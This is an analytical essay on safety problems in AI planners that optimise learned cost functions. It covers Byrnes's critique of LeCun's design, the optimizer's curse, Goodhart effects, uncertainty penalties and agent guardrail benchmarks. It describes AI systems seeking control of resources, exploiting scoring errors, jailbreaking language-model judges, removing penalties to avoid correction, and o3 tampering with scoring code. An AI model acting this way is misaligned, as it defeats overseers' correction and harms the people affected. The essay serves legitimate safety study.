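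His first criticism concerns the ordinary drives. Suppose a capable robot has a cost term for low battery, and its world model predicts that people might not recharge it. Plans that secure its power supply then score better, whether the robot flatters the staff or arranges to recharge itself without asking. A cost term for physical damage favours plans that stop people from causing it, and a curiosity term favours plans that keep new experiences coming without anyone's permission. Control, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

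Byrnes argues that removing the three drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the system well would not be enough either, because people without a conscience also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and kind treatment doesn't make them kind.

LeCun's social terms are supposed to supply the missing kindness. Since LeCun doesn't say how to build them, Byrnes fills in a plausible method. Engineers collect video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

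- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby feeling joy?
- Is the robot in people's company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

The engineers train a network to predict a weighted average in which pain counts negatively, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they deliriously thank it for more. This scene would get top marks on the first four questions and show no pain. Byrnes uses it to illustrate what the score permits and doesn't predict this exact scene. A commenter objected that some moral theories might approve of it. Byrnes replied that countless other strange outcomes would also score highly, and that no moral theory gives strong reason to welcome whichever one the planner found.

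The deeper problem is that two learned components have to work on cases unlike any in their training. The social score has to judge scenes that nobody rated, and the critic has to estimate the future cost of situations the system has never been in. Both tasks are harder than ordinary generalisation because the planner searches for low scores, so it will tend to find cases where a component's score is too low. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own and finds that a certain visual texture makes the score extremely good. In another, a future system that can invent technology considers plans unlike anything in history, and the critic wrongly rates one of them as excellent.

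In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes restates the argument to cover all systems that choose actions by search or reinforcement learning, and names AMI Labs among the companies building them. He says a clever system might understand what its programmers meant, but its search would still follow the code of the cost function, because no step of the algorithm refers to their intentions. Having many cost terms doesn't help, he argues, unless one of them amounts to real concern for people. For example, a system that pursues paperclips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that pursues only paperclips.

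Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists, because human brains contain one. He guesses that writing out the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

### How search finds the errors in a harm score

This could happen when the hospital robot takes insulin across the building. Its cost function is the number of minutes a plan takes plus 100 times the plan's estimated harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. Plan A follows the main corridor, takes 10 minutes and harms nobody. Plan B cuts through the physiotherapy room and takes 4 minutes, but passes close to a patient who is learning to walk again. The world model predicts the scene correctly, but engineers trained the harm score on healthy staff who step aside, so it gives plan B a harm of 0.02 when the true figure is 0.5.

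| | Minutes | Estimated harm | True harm | Planner's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 4 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 6 | 54 |

The planner picks B. A guardrail that forbids any plan with an estimated harm above 0.05 doesn't help, because it relies on the same estimate. Both safeguards work as written, and an inspector who read the cost function would find a heavy penalty for harm and a strict limit on it.

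Raising the harm weight above 300 or lowering the limit to 0.01 would make the planner choose A. But either change would also rule out harmless plans whose estimated harm is slightly high, and neither would stop a dangerous plan whose estimated harm is zero.

A better search makes the same harm score more dangerous. Suppose the score badly underestimates one plan in a thousand. If the planner draws *N* plans independently, the chance that at least one of them is of this kind is

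$$1 - 0.999^N$$

If each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a hidden harm, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 10 plans and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The planner won't always choose a plan with a hidden harm, but such plans often have an advantage because ignoring a patient's needs tends to save time.

Engineers could add a penalty for plans that look unlike the training cases. Byrnes accepts that this would work up to a point, but it would also suppress new ideas, which are the main reason for building a planner that searches widely. He expects developers to be disappointed and gradually turn the penalty down. His objection is much stronger for an AI scientist than for a delivery robot, since a hospital loses little if its robot never thinks of an original route. For narrow jobs in familiar places, a cautious cost function could be both useful and reasonably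 safe. (The planner can also go wrong because its predictions are false, which is a separate problem.)

### Proposed repairs

One reader of Byrnes's 2023 post pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states instead of raw video, which might make the score harder to fool. Byrnes agreed that this could ease one of the two generalisation problems, but thought people would find latent states harder to label than scenes.

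Another reader proposed scoring each outcome by how people today would judge it if they knew all about it and nobody had coerced or manipulated them. This would reject the heroin drips. Byrnes replied that LeCun's version is so poor that it is easy to improve on, but that nobody has yet proposed a cost function that gives strong reason to expect a safe system. The reader's version would still need a network to estimate people's judgement, and the planner could exploit that network's errors.

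Another comment described an agent that keeps its cost low by avoiding finding out about harm. For example, a hospital robot whose cost rises when it sees patients in distress could lower that cost by staying away from their wards.

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) offers the most developed defence. It adds an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, LeCun's layered world model. The controller tracks how much of a plan's score comes from social terms and how much from practical ones such as saving power. Practical terms would normally contribute most of the score for fine movements, and social terms most of the score for a whole day's plan. If practical terms contributed an unusually large share of the score for a day's plan, the controller would make the system reconsider it. The controller would probably miss plan B, because it uses the same scores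 as the planner and cannot detect a harm they leave out.

Leventov also suggests training critics to judge whether plans respect ethics, psychology and other human disciplines. He concedes that this is hard to do and guarantees nothing, but points out that training language models on human feedback guarantees nothing either. A commenter replied that it would be unclear what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov's follow-up, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training* (2023), proposes that the planner learn from an "exemplary actor" built on a language model, so the planner's good conduct would depend on the language model's.

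### Whether LeCun has answered

LeCun does not seem to have replied directly to Byrnes's post. An undated forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, complains that he has answered no criticism. This is weak evidence, because the post mistakes LeCun's description of ordinary reinforcement learning for a description of his own cost module.

In the 2024 lecture, LeCun said that developers would solve alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). He compared designing objectives to making laws, which societies have long done for people and for organisations more capable than any person. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, but Byrnes's argument doesn't need that desire, since his robot seeks control of its charger only because of the battery term. LeCun listed learning cost modules and preventing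 bad plans in uncertain situations among the problems still to solve, conceding part of the criticism.

By 2026 LeCun was more dismissive of the risks. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable", blamed badly designed sandboxes, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

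He may be right about the sandboxes, but his remark also fits the failure Byrnes expects from cost functions, where a system does what its developers asked for instead of what they meant. And if a leading company's sandboxes aren't secure, testing a powerful planner in one is less reassuring.

LeCun told an audience in Seoul later in October that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to Park's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He argued that AI improves gradually and that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, though in 2024 he had called these models uncontrollable. He added that robots will need to do things they were not trained to do. Byrnes expects a learned harm score to fail in that situation, and LeCun did not explain in these remarks what would make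 it reliable there.

### Correcting the objective along the way

Some reinforcement-learning researchers share LeCun's hope of improving objectives by trial and error. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own long-term interaction with the world. Its rewards would come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a learned function would combine suitable measurements into a reward and adjust it in response to the user's feedback. If the system began to worry people, their reactions would change the reward before the system did serious harm.

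Byrnes answered them in a 2025 post with nearly the same title as the one about LeCun, and in 2026 he listed both proposals among objectives with horrifying consequences "if ruthlessly maximized". As Byrnes explains, a system rewarded when a supervisor presses an "approve" button could earn the reward by being helpful. A sufficiently capable system could also get the button pressed by kidnapping the supervisor's children, and feedback that the system controls can't correct it.

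Byrnes accepts that people can fix today's agents as faults appear, because the agents are too limited to interfere. But he argues that a more capable planner would predict the fix, and its search would favour plans that prevent it. He adds that a learned critic has no basis for predicting a penalty that has never applied in the system's experience, so the system might remove the penalty from its own code before it applied.

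LeCun's design partly guards against this because its hard-wired cost terms score predicted states directly. A penalty for crushing someone's hand applies to a predicted accident even if no such accident has ever happened. This protection covers only the steps that the planner simulates. Beyond them, the system depends on the critic, which has no examples of such accidents to learn from.

### Why the same problem is milder in language models

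Developers of language models also use learned scores, which come from reward models trained to imitate people's judgements of answers. Chatbots trained this way work, so maximising a learned score isn't always disastrous. They work partly because this training adjusts their behaviour only lightly. As Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 2*, it uses far less computing power than pretraining, and developers set it up to keep the model close to where it started.

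A common method subtracts a penalty for drifting from the score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the learned score of an answer *y*, π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term measures how much the two models differ. In the best solution, an answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. If the reward model overrates a bizarre answer by 5 points, and the original model would give that answer one time in a million, training with β equal to 1 makes it about 150 times as likely, which is still less than once in 6,000 attempts. A planner using the same score would choose that answer every time its search found it.

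More pressure on the score brings the danger back. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the small models' scores and checked them against the large one. As the selection became stronger, the true score rose at first and then fell, although the imitated score kept improving. When they drew many answers and kept the best one, the true score followed a simple curve:

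$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here, *d* is the square root of the KL term above and measures how far the selection moves answers from the model's usual ones, while α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls. Larger reward models did better. A penalty for drifting did not raise the true score at a given distance, which suggests that it had the same benefit as stopping early. A simple planner also draws many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, so the result is directly relevant to planners, though the experiment used only text.

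Training on checkable tasks can also lead to specification gaming, where a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. In one old example, a program was evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. It requested moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a win.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that one reason might be that o3 could usually see the scoring code in the first set but not in the second. These rates come from a 2025 model, so they are weak evidence of how often agents in late 2026 cheat. The difference between the two sets is more relevant to AI planning systems, because they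 can check every candidate plan against their own scoring rule.

Byrnes expects better tests to reduce the harm that training on checkable tasks does to a model's conduct, but doubts they can eliminate it. Language models therefore have a milder form of the planner's problem, and it gets worse with more of this training.

### Letting a language model judge the plans

Developers could combine the two designs by stating the objective in words and having a language model score the futures a planner predicts. The hospital might write "deliver the insulin before lunch, and don't wake or frighten anyone". Another component would turn each predicted state into a picture or a description, and the language model would rate how well it fits the instruction. A language model trained on physiotherapists' notes would probably take into account that a patient learning to walk can't jump aside, and would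 rate plan B's harm far above 0.02.

Using a language model as the judge would bring the natural-language prior back into a planner as knowledge about what people want, and it partly answers the complaint that cost functions are code. But the judge is still a learned component. Byrnes imagines giving a resourceful person years to practise and paying her to get the highest possible marks from such a judge. He expects she would become an expert in jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into responding as it shouldn't. A planner could do something similar without any intention to deceive, because its search favours descriptions that the judge misreads.

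The risk depends on how the planner uses the language-model judge. If it searches for the plan with the highest rating, it may choose a harmful plan that the judge has overrated. It could instead minimise something simple, such as time, and submit only its chosen plan to the judge for approval. The search would then not directly favour plans that the judge misjudges, although repeated submissions would bring back some of that effect. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and its errors are independent, a planner that submits up to 100 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting one approved. If the robot has to call a nurse after three rejections, the chance is about 3%. Vetting one plan is also much faster than scoring thousands, which matters when a robot has to replan before it reaches the next door.

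## Planning with a model that is wrong in places

A planner predicts the results of an action before taking it, which should make it safer than a system that acts on habit. If the hospital robot's world model predicts that a plan will send a trolley into a patient, the planner can reject that plan. But this check depends on accurate predictions, and even with a perfect cost function, a planner tends to choose plans that score better than they should because of errors in its world model.

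In their survey of 163 works, Wang and colleagues trace how an error of this kind passes through observation, memory, prediction, evaluation, action and feedback. They imagine a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's latent state loses the obstacle's position, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. They conclude that accurate prediction alone can't establish safety.

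### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares *N* plans by their predicted value, where higher is better. Each predicted value *P* is the plan's true value *V* plus an error *E*:

$$P = V + E, \qquad V \sim \mathcal{N}(0, t^2), \qquad E \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

True values and errors both follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviations (spreads) of *t* and *s*, and the errors are independent of the true values. Predicted values then have a spread of √(*s*² + *t*²). The highest of *N* predicted values is on average *m*(*N*) times that spread, where *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. The error contributes a share *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the variance, and on average it makes up the same share of any given predicted value. The model therefore overrates the chosen plan by an average of

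$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2} \times m(N)\sqrt{s^2+t^2} \;=\; \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\; m(N)$$

With *s* = *t* = 1, the averages are:

| Plans compared | *m*(*N*) | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Its true value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The chosen plan is still better than average here, and a wider search finds a better one. But anyone who relies on the plan's predicted value will be too confident, and more so as the search widens.

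Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of why planners that use visual world models fail, proves that error affects the choice only when it differs between candidate plans. When the plans are about equally good in reality, the chosen one looks better than it is by about *s*√(2 log *N*), which is close to the formula above when *t* is small.

The curse does more damage when the model predicts the value of some plans more accurately than others. Suppose 500 of the robot's 1,000 plans use familiar corridors, where the prediction errors have a spread of 0.1, and 500 use a wing under renovation, where the errors have a spread of 3. True values have a spread of 1 in both groups. The best-looking familiar plan has a predicted value of about 3.1 and a true value of about 3.0. The best-looking unfamiliar plan has a predicted value of about 9.6, so the planner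 will almost always choose it, but its true value is about 1.0.

A robot-planning experiment shows how little a search can gain when it ranks plans with a weak score. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) took 64 situations from four tasks, generated 16 candidate action sequences for each, and ran all 1,024 of them. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and always choosing the best candidate would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. Choosing with the best score tested, a learned estimate of value, succeeded 51.6% of the time, a gain over random choice small enough to be due to chance.

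### Errors with heavy tails

The bell curve is an optimistic assumption because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a selector that accepts only options whose predicted value is above some threshold. If the errors have heavy tails and the true values have sufficiently lighter ones, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back down to the average of all options. If the errors have thin enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options keeps growing as the threshold rises.

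The forum post that preceded the paper, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains why. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average are also at least 5 above it. A very high total therefore most likely comes from a fairly good plan combined with a fairly large error. When errors have heavy tails, a single enormous error is more likely, so the top-scoring plan is usually an ordinary one that the model has badly overrated.

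"Catastrophic" here means that the planner does no better than picking a candidate at random. One commenter objected that this isn't very bad, since a random choice is where the selection started. The post's writers replied that a random choice by a very capable system could itself be a disaster. For a hospital robot, the harm depends on which candidates it might pick at random.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models. The models' scores for text from a language model looked roughly bell-shaped, which suggests that their errors have thin tails. A world model's errors could be different, because a single wrong fact, such as a doorway where there is a wall, can change the value of a plan.

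Commenters on the post also doubted that errors are independent of true values. A measure usually fails in particular kinds of situation, and search can lead to them. In one commenter's example, errors are bell-shaped but large for mediocre options and absent for the very good and very bad ones. Strict selection then mostly finds mediocre options with errors that happen to raise their scores, so even thin-tailed errors don't guarantee a large benefit.

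### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing planner, is a good test case because its search clearly works. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

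The predictions were almost exact a step or two ahead and got steadily worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's usual way of playing. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the better strategies the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model can miss a good strategy because the model doesn't predict that it is good.

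He and colleagues next tested how much the model could contribute to a search. MuZero normally uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value estimate to judge the positions it reaches. They replaced the value estimate with simulated play inside the model, then ran the search with and without the policy's suggestions. Without the suggestions, the search worked to some extent in pole balancing, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two environments. The policy's suggestions helped the search avoid many of the action sequences that the model misjudged.

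The study measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show that MuZero's search favours overrated plans. It also covers one algorithm, whose model predicts only what matters for the score. But it suggests that MuZero plans well partly because its search stays close to what MuZero already does. Staying close also makes the search less likely to find something new.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

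A planner can also be free to leave familiar ground but pay for doing so. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed such a method for systems that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. They train several networks to predict the next state and reward, and each network also predicts its own margin of error. For every imagined step, MOPO takes the largest of these margins, *u*, and subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted reward:

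$$\tilde{r}(z,a) = \hat{r}(z,a) - \lambda\, u(z,a)$$

Here *z* is the state, *a* the action and λ the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on imagined experience with the reduced rewards. A planner could subtract the same penalty when comparing plans. In the hospital example, a penalty of three times the error spread would reduce the score of the best-looking unfamiliar plan from about 9.6 to 0.6, but that of the best familiar plan only from 3.1 to 2.8. The planner would then usually choose the familiar plan.

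If *u* never understates the effect of the model's errors, the penalised total is a lower bound on what the policy will really earn. Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy π̂ satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\bigl[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)\bigr]$$

where η is a policy's true total reward and ε is the total uncertainty the policy meets in the model. A policy that earns a lot in well-understood situations therefore sets a floor for the result.

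MOPO beat the same kind of training without the penalty in 11 of 12 tests, each of which paired a simulated robot with a data set. On one walking task it scored 44.6 against 7.6, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It also learned to run at a new angle from recordings of a robot running straight ahead, and did better than the best recorded run. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later adapted the penalty for real robots.

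MOPO did worse with recordings that had little variety. On one such walking task it scored 17.8, while a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3. The practical version also lacks the guarantee, because the networks estimate their own margins and can give a wrong prediction a small margin. Search will favour plans where the prediction is too good and the margin is too small.

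Researchers also dispute why the penalty helps. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned models with the true dynamics, which removed every prediction error and reduced the penalties to zero. Penalty-based methods then failed completely in most environments. The penalty must therefore have been preventing some other failure as well, so good benchmark scores alone don't show that it protects against false predictions.

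### Putting a limit on predicted harm

Engineers can also set a limit on predicted harm instead of deducting points for uncertainty. The planner in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) does this by predicting reward and harm separately. It refines its plans over several rounds, much as the planner in *V-JEPA 2* does, though some of its action sequences come from a policy trained to earn reward. The main difference is that if too few sequences stay under the harm limit, it ranks every sequence by lowest predicted harm. Otherwise, it discards those over the limit and ranks the rest by predicted reward.

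A robot in danger therefore looks for safe options first and returns to its task only when it has enough of them. The developers also built a version that uses the world model only during training, to teach a policy to balance reward against harm. In five simulated tasks where robots had to avoid obstacles using camera images, this version earned about as much reward as an earlier method called LAMBDA, with 94.3% less harm. This result is evidence for training a policy with a world model, and only indirect evidence for planning with one at run time. The run-time planner earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, but it struggled to find a skilful way to push a box.

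The harm limit depends on the same world model as everything else. Suppose a plan's true harm is above the limit by twice the spread of the prediction errors. About 2.3% of such plans will appear to be under the limit. If the planner considers 1,000 of them, about 23 will pass, and it will then choose among the survivors by reward. Huang and colleagues found that the world model's size and training strongly affected how far their system could reduce harm. They also trained it separately for each task, with simulators that reported every collision. A hospital has no such instrument for frightened patients. (Formal proofs that a plan stays within its limits also need a trustworthy model.)

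### Short plans and frequent replanning

The simplest remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead and then look again. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) supports this for planners that predict latent states, as *V-JEPA 2* does, by proving an upper limit on how much worse the chosen actions can be than the best ones. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Typical losses may be smaller than the limit, but some measurements also suggest that longer plans are less reliable. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted reward exceeded actual reward by about 2.1 points for 10-step plans and 2.5 points for 30-step plans, though the two figures come from partly different sets of models.

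That study also suggests that search isn't to blame for every poor result. All the planners it compared were too optimistic by similar amounts, which it attributes to how the value estimate was fitted. It found no evidence that a planner that follows the model's gradients exploits errors more than one that samples plans at random. By contrast, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports that standard sampling planners sometimes choose plans that exploit errors in published world models, and that the models can't detect these plans.

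Short plans miss later harm. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a longer imagined future reveals later consequences but exposes more model error. A perfect model doesn't remove the problem with short plans. Huang and colleagues included a planner that used the simulator itself instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it couldn't estimate harm beyond its short horizon.

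Replanning can also repeat a mistake. *Stuck in Place* describes planners that start each search from the previous plan and use a world model that wrongly favours staying still. Each new plan repeats the old one, so the robot never moves. The paper breaks the loop by restarting some searches from random plans and by storing recent prediction errors so that the planner can correct similar predictions. A stalled robot is mostly a nuisance, but a robot's first step can also cause harm, such as hitting someone. Replanning helps least in that case because the new observation arrives too late to prevent the harm.

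### World models as a check on language-model agents

Developers also use world models to check a language-model agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The world model is often itself a language model, trained or prompted to predict what a command or tool will do. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) tested two such models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short computer scripts designed to be hard to predict, 100 in each of seven categories. It compared each prediction with a real run of up to 30 seconds.

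The models predicted the exact output of 48% and 23% of the scripts. The widely quoted 95% failure rate comes from Qwen-AgentWorld and covers only scripts that depend on outside facts, such as the current time or the state of a network connection. Many of these facts are impossible to infer from the script, and the test counted any difference in the output as a failure. These figures are not a good guide to performance on ordinary commands.

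The pattern of errors is more worrying, because the models were biased towards predicting success. When a script finished normally, they correctly predicted its exit code, which reports success or failure, 97% and 88% of the time. When it ran out of time or memory, they did so only 49% and 1% of the time. A safety check can't tell good actions from bad ones if the model predicts success for both. A bias that raised every action's score by the same amount would be harmless, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

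Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured how such checks affect agents. They ran four language models on digital office work and household tasks in three conditions. In the first, the agents had no predictions. In the second, they could ask for a prediction. In the third, they had to pass a check that could block an action and request a new one. The table compares the first and third conditions. The office score measures how well an agent respected limits on tools and information, and the household figure is the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

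| Agent | Office safety score, no predictions | Office safety score, compulsory checks | Safe household successes, no predictions | Safe household successes, compulsory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Compulsory checks made all four agents safer at office work, but only one did better at household tasks. With the checks, the agents used about six times as many tokens on office work and three times as many on household tasks. Optional predictions helped less, and two agents became less safe at office work when they had access to them.

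The benefits may not come from foresight. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, its office safety score rose by another 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1, but completion was only 13.7. An agent that faces constant objections takes fewer actions, so it causes less harm. Running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, which shows its true immediate effect, gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictions. Better single-step forecasts would therefore probably not have helped this agent much. In separate tests on recorded tasks, several world models missed many more of the risky actions when they had to look more than one step ahead.

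These agents proposed one action at a time, so the results provide little evidence about the optimizer's curse. They do show that a system can fail to act on a warning available to it. A world-model planner has an advantage here, because its algorithm must use the predicted harm when it ranks plans.

### How safely language models plan

Language models make different mistakes when they plan physical tasks themselves. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks. Each model received a formal description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, but no list of dangers. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. A program checked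 every plan against exact rules, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

The main comparison covered 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced a workable plan for all but 0.4% of tasks, but over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly a fifth of its workable plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share of plans that avoided danger, workable or not, stayed between 38% and 57%. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

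These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for agents of late 2026 could be quite different. But the result is a reason not to rely on the natural-language prior. The models' training text surely included the fact that knives are dangerous to children, and many models still made plans that ignored it. Breaches of privacy and social norms, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, were especially common among the tasks where most models failed to account for the danger.

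Comparing these failure rates with SafeDreamer's 94.3% reduction in harm doesn't show that planners are safer, because SafeDreamer had a signal for every collision during training, while the language models had to work out the dangers for themselves. If engineers copied DESPITE's danger rules into a planner's cost function and gave it an exact model of the tasks, it could avoid nearly all the dangerous plans, but only because they had given it the answers.

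In a matched comparison, the planner and the language model would have to be equally capable, control the same robot and have the same information about what counts as harm. Some dangers would have to be missing from the training data, the instructions and the cost function. The testers would record what the robot did, and count refusing or standing still as a failure to complete the task. They would repeat the test in unfamiliar surroundings. They would also run it with 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 candidate plans, to find out whether extra search makes the planner safer or only makes its predictions look better. The language model should get comparable computing time to reason and check its own plans.

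## Attaching a goal to a learned representation

A cost function can only score what its inputs describe. To keep the patient in bed 12 well, the hospital robot's planner needs a number that rises when a predicted future is bad for that patient. A learned world model doesn't supply that number. Its latent state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, arranged during training to make prediction easy.

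The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* avoids the problem by measuring the distance to the latent state of a goal photograph. This works for moving a cup, but a goal photograph of a healthy patient would also specify the pose, the blanket and the light from the window, and many sick patients look healthy. Engineers could instead train a probe, a small network that predicts one fact from the latent state, on examples that nurses have labelled, and use its output in the cost function.

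### When the model relearns its representation

A probe works only while the world model's numbers keep the same arrangement. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, one for the robot's distance from the bed and one for the patient's distress, and the cost function uses only the second. If further training swaps them, the world model predicts exactly as well as before. But the unchanged cost function now penalises distance from the bed, so the robot would crowd the patient and ignore their distress.

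The swap is a simple case of a rotation (loosely speaking, since mathematicians would call this one a reflection). If the cost is a weighted sum of the latent numbers with weights *w*, and retraining applies a rotation *Q*, then

$$z' = Qz \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w \cdot z = (Qw) \cdot z'$$

The old weights give the wrong score for the new state *z'*, so engineers need *Qw* instead. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) analyse a simplified relative of the method that trained V-JEPA 2's encoder. They prove that, under certain conditions, this simplified method determines the representation only up to a rotation, so every rotated version is an equally good solution.

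If the new representation is only a rotation of the old one, the cost function is easy to repair. Engineers can run the same stored images through the old and new encoders, and if each latent state has *k* numbers, *k* suitable pairs of states are enough to recover the rotation. The repair is much harder when the new representation groups situations differently.

Either kind of change is a problem for LeCun's intrinsic cost, which he hard-wires so that learning can't corrupt it. If its inputs come from an encoder that keeps learning, what it measures can change even though the formula stays the same. Engineers could freeze the encoder, as *V-JEPA 2* did, but then the robot couldn't learn distinctions that the encoder had missed. They could refit the cost function after every update, but then it would no longer be fixed, and its safety would depend on the refitting. Or they could use only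 raw sensor readings such as battery charge, whose meaning doesn't depend on learning, but no sensor measures whether a patient is well.

### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc described the harder case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

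His proposed repair translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

A program finds the translation φ by searching for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program matched the ends to each other and split the new center cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells, so the agent still goes to the right end.

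The same translation gives an odder result for a goal that de Blanc didn't try, standing in the third of the four cells:

| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the old goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the old goal was the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent would now go to the fourth cell, which is still one step from the right end but no longer third from the left. The programmers may have meant either description, and the two models contain no information about which.

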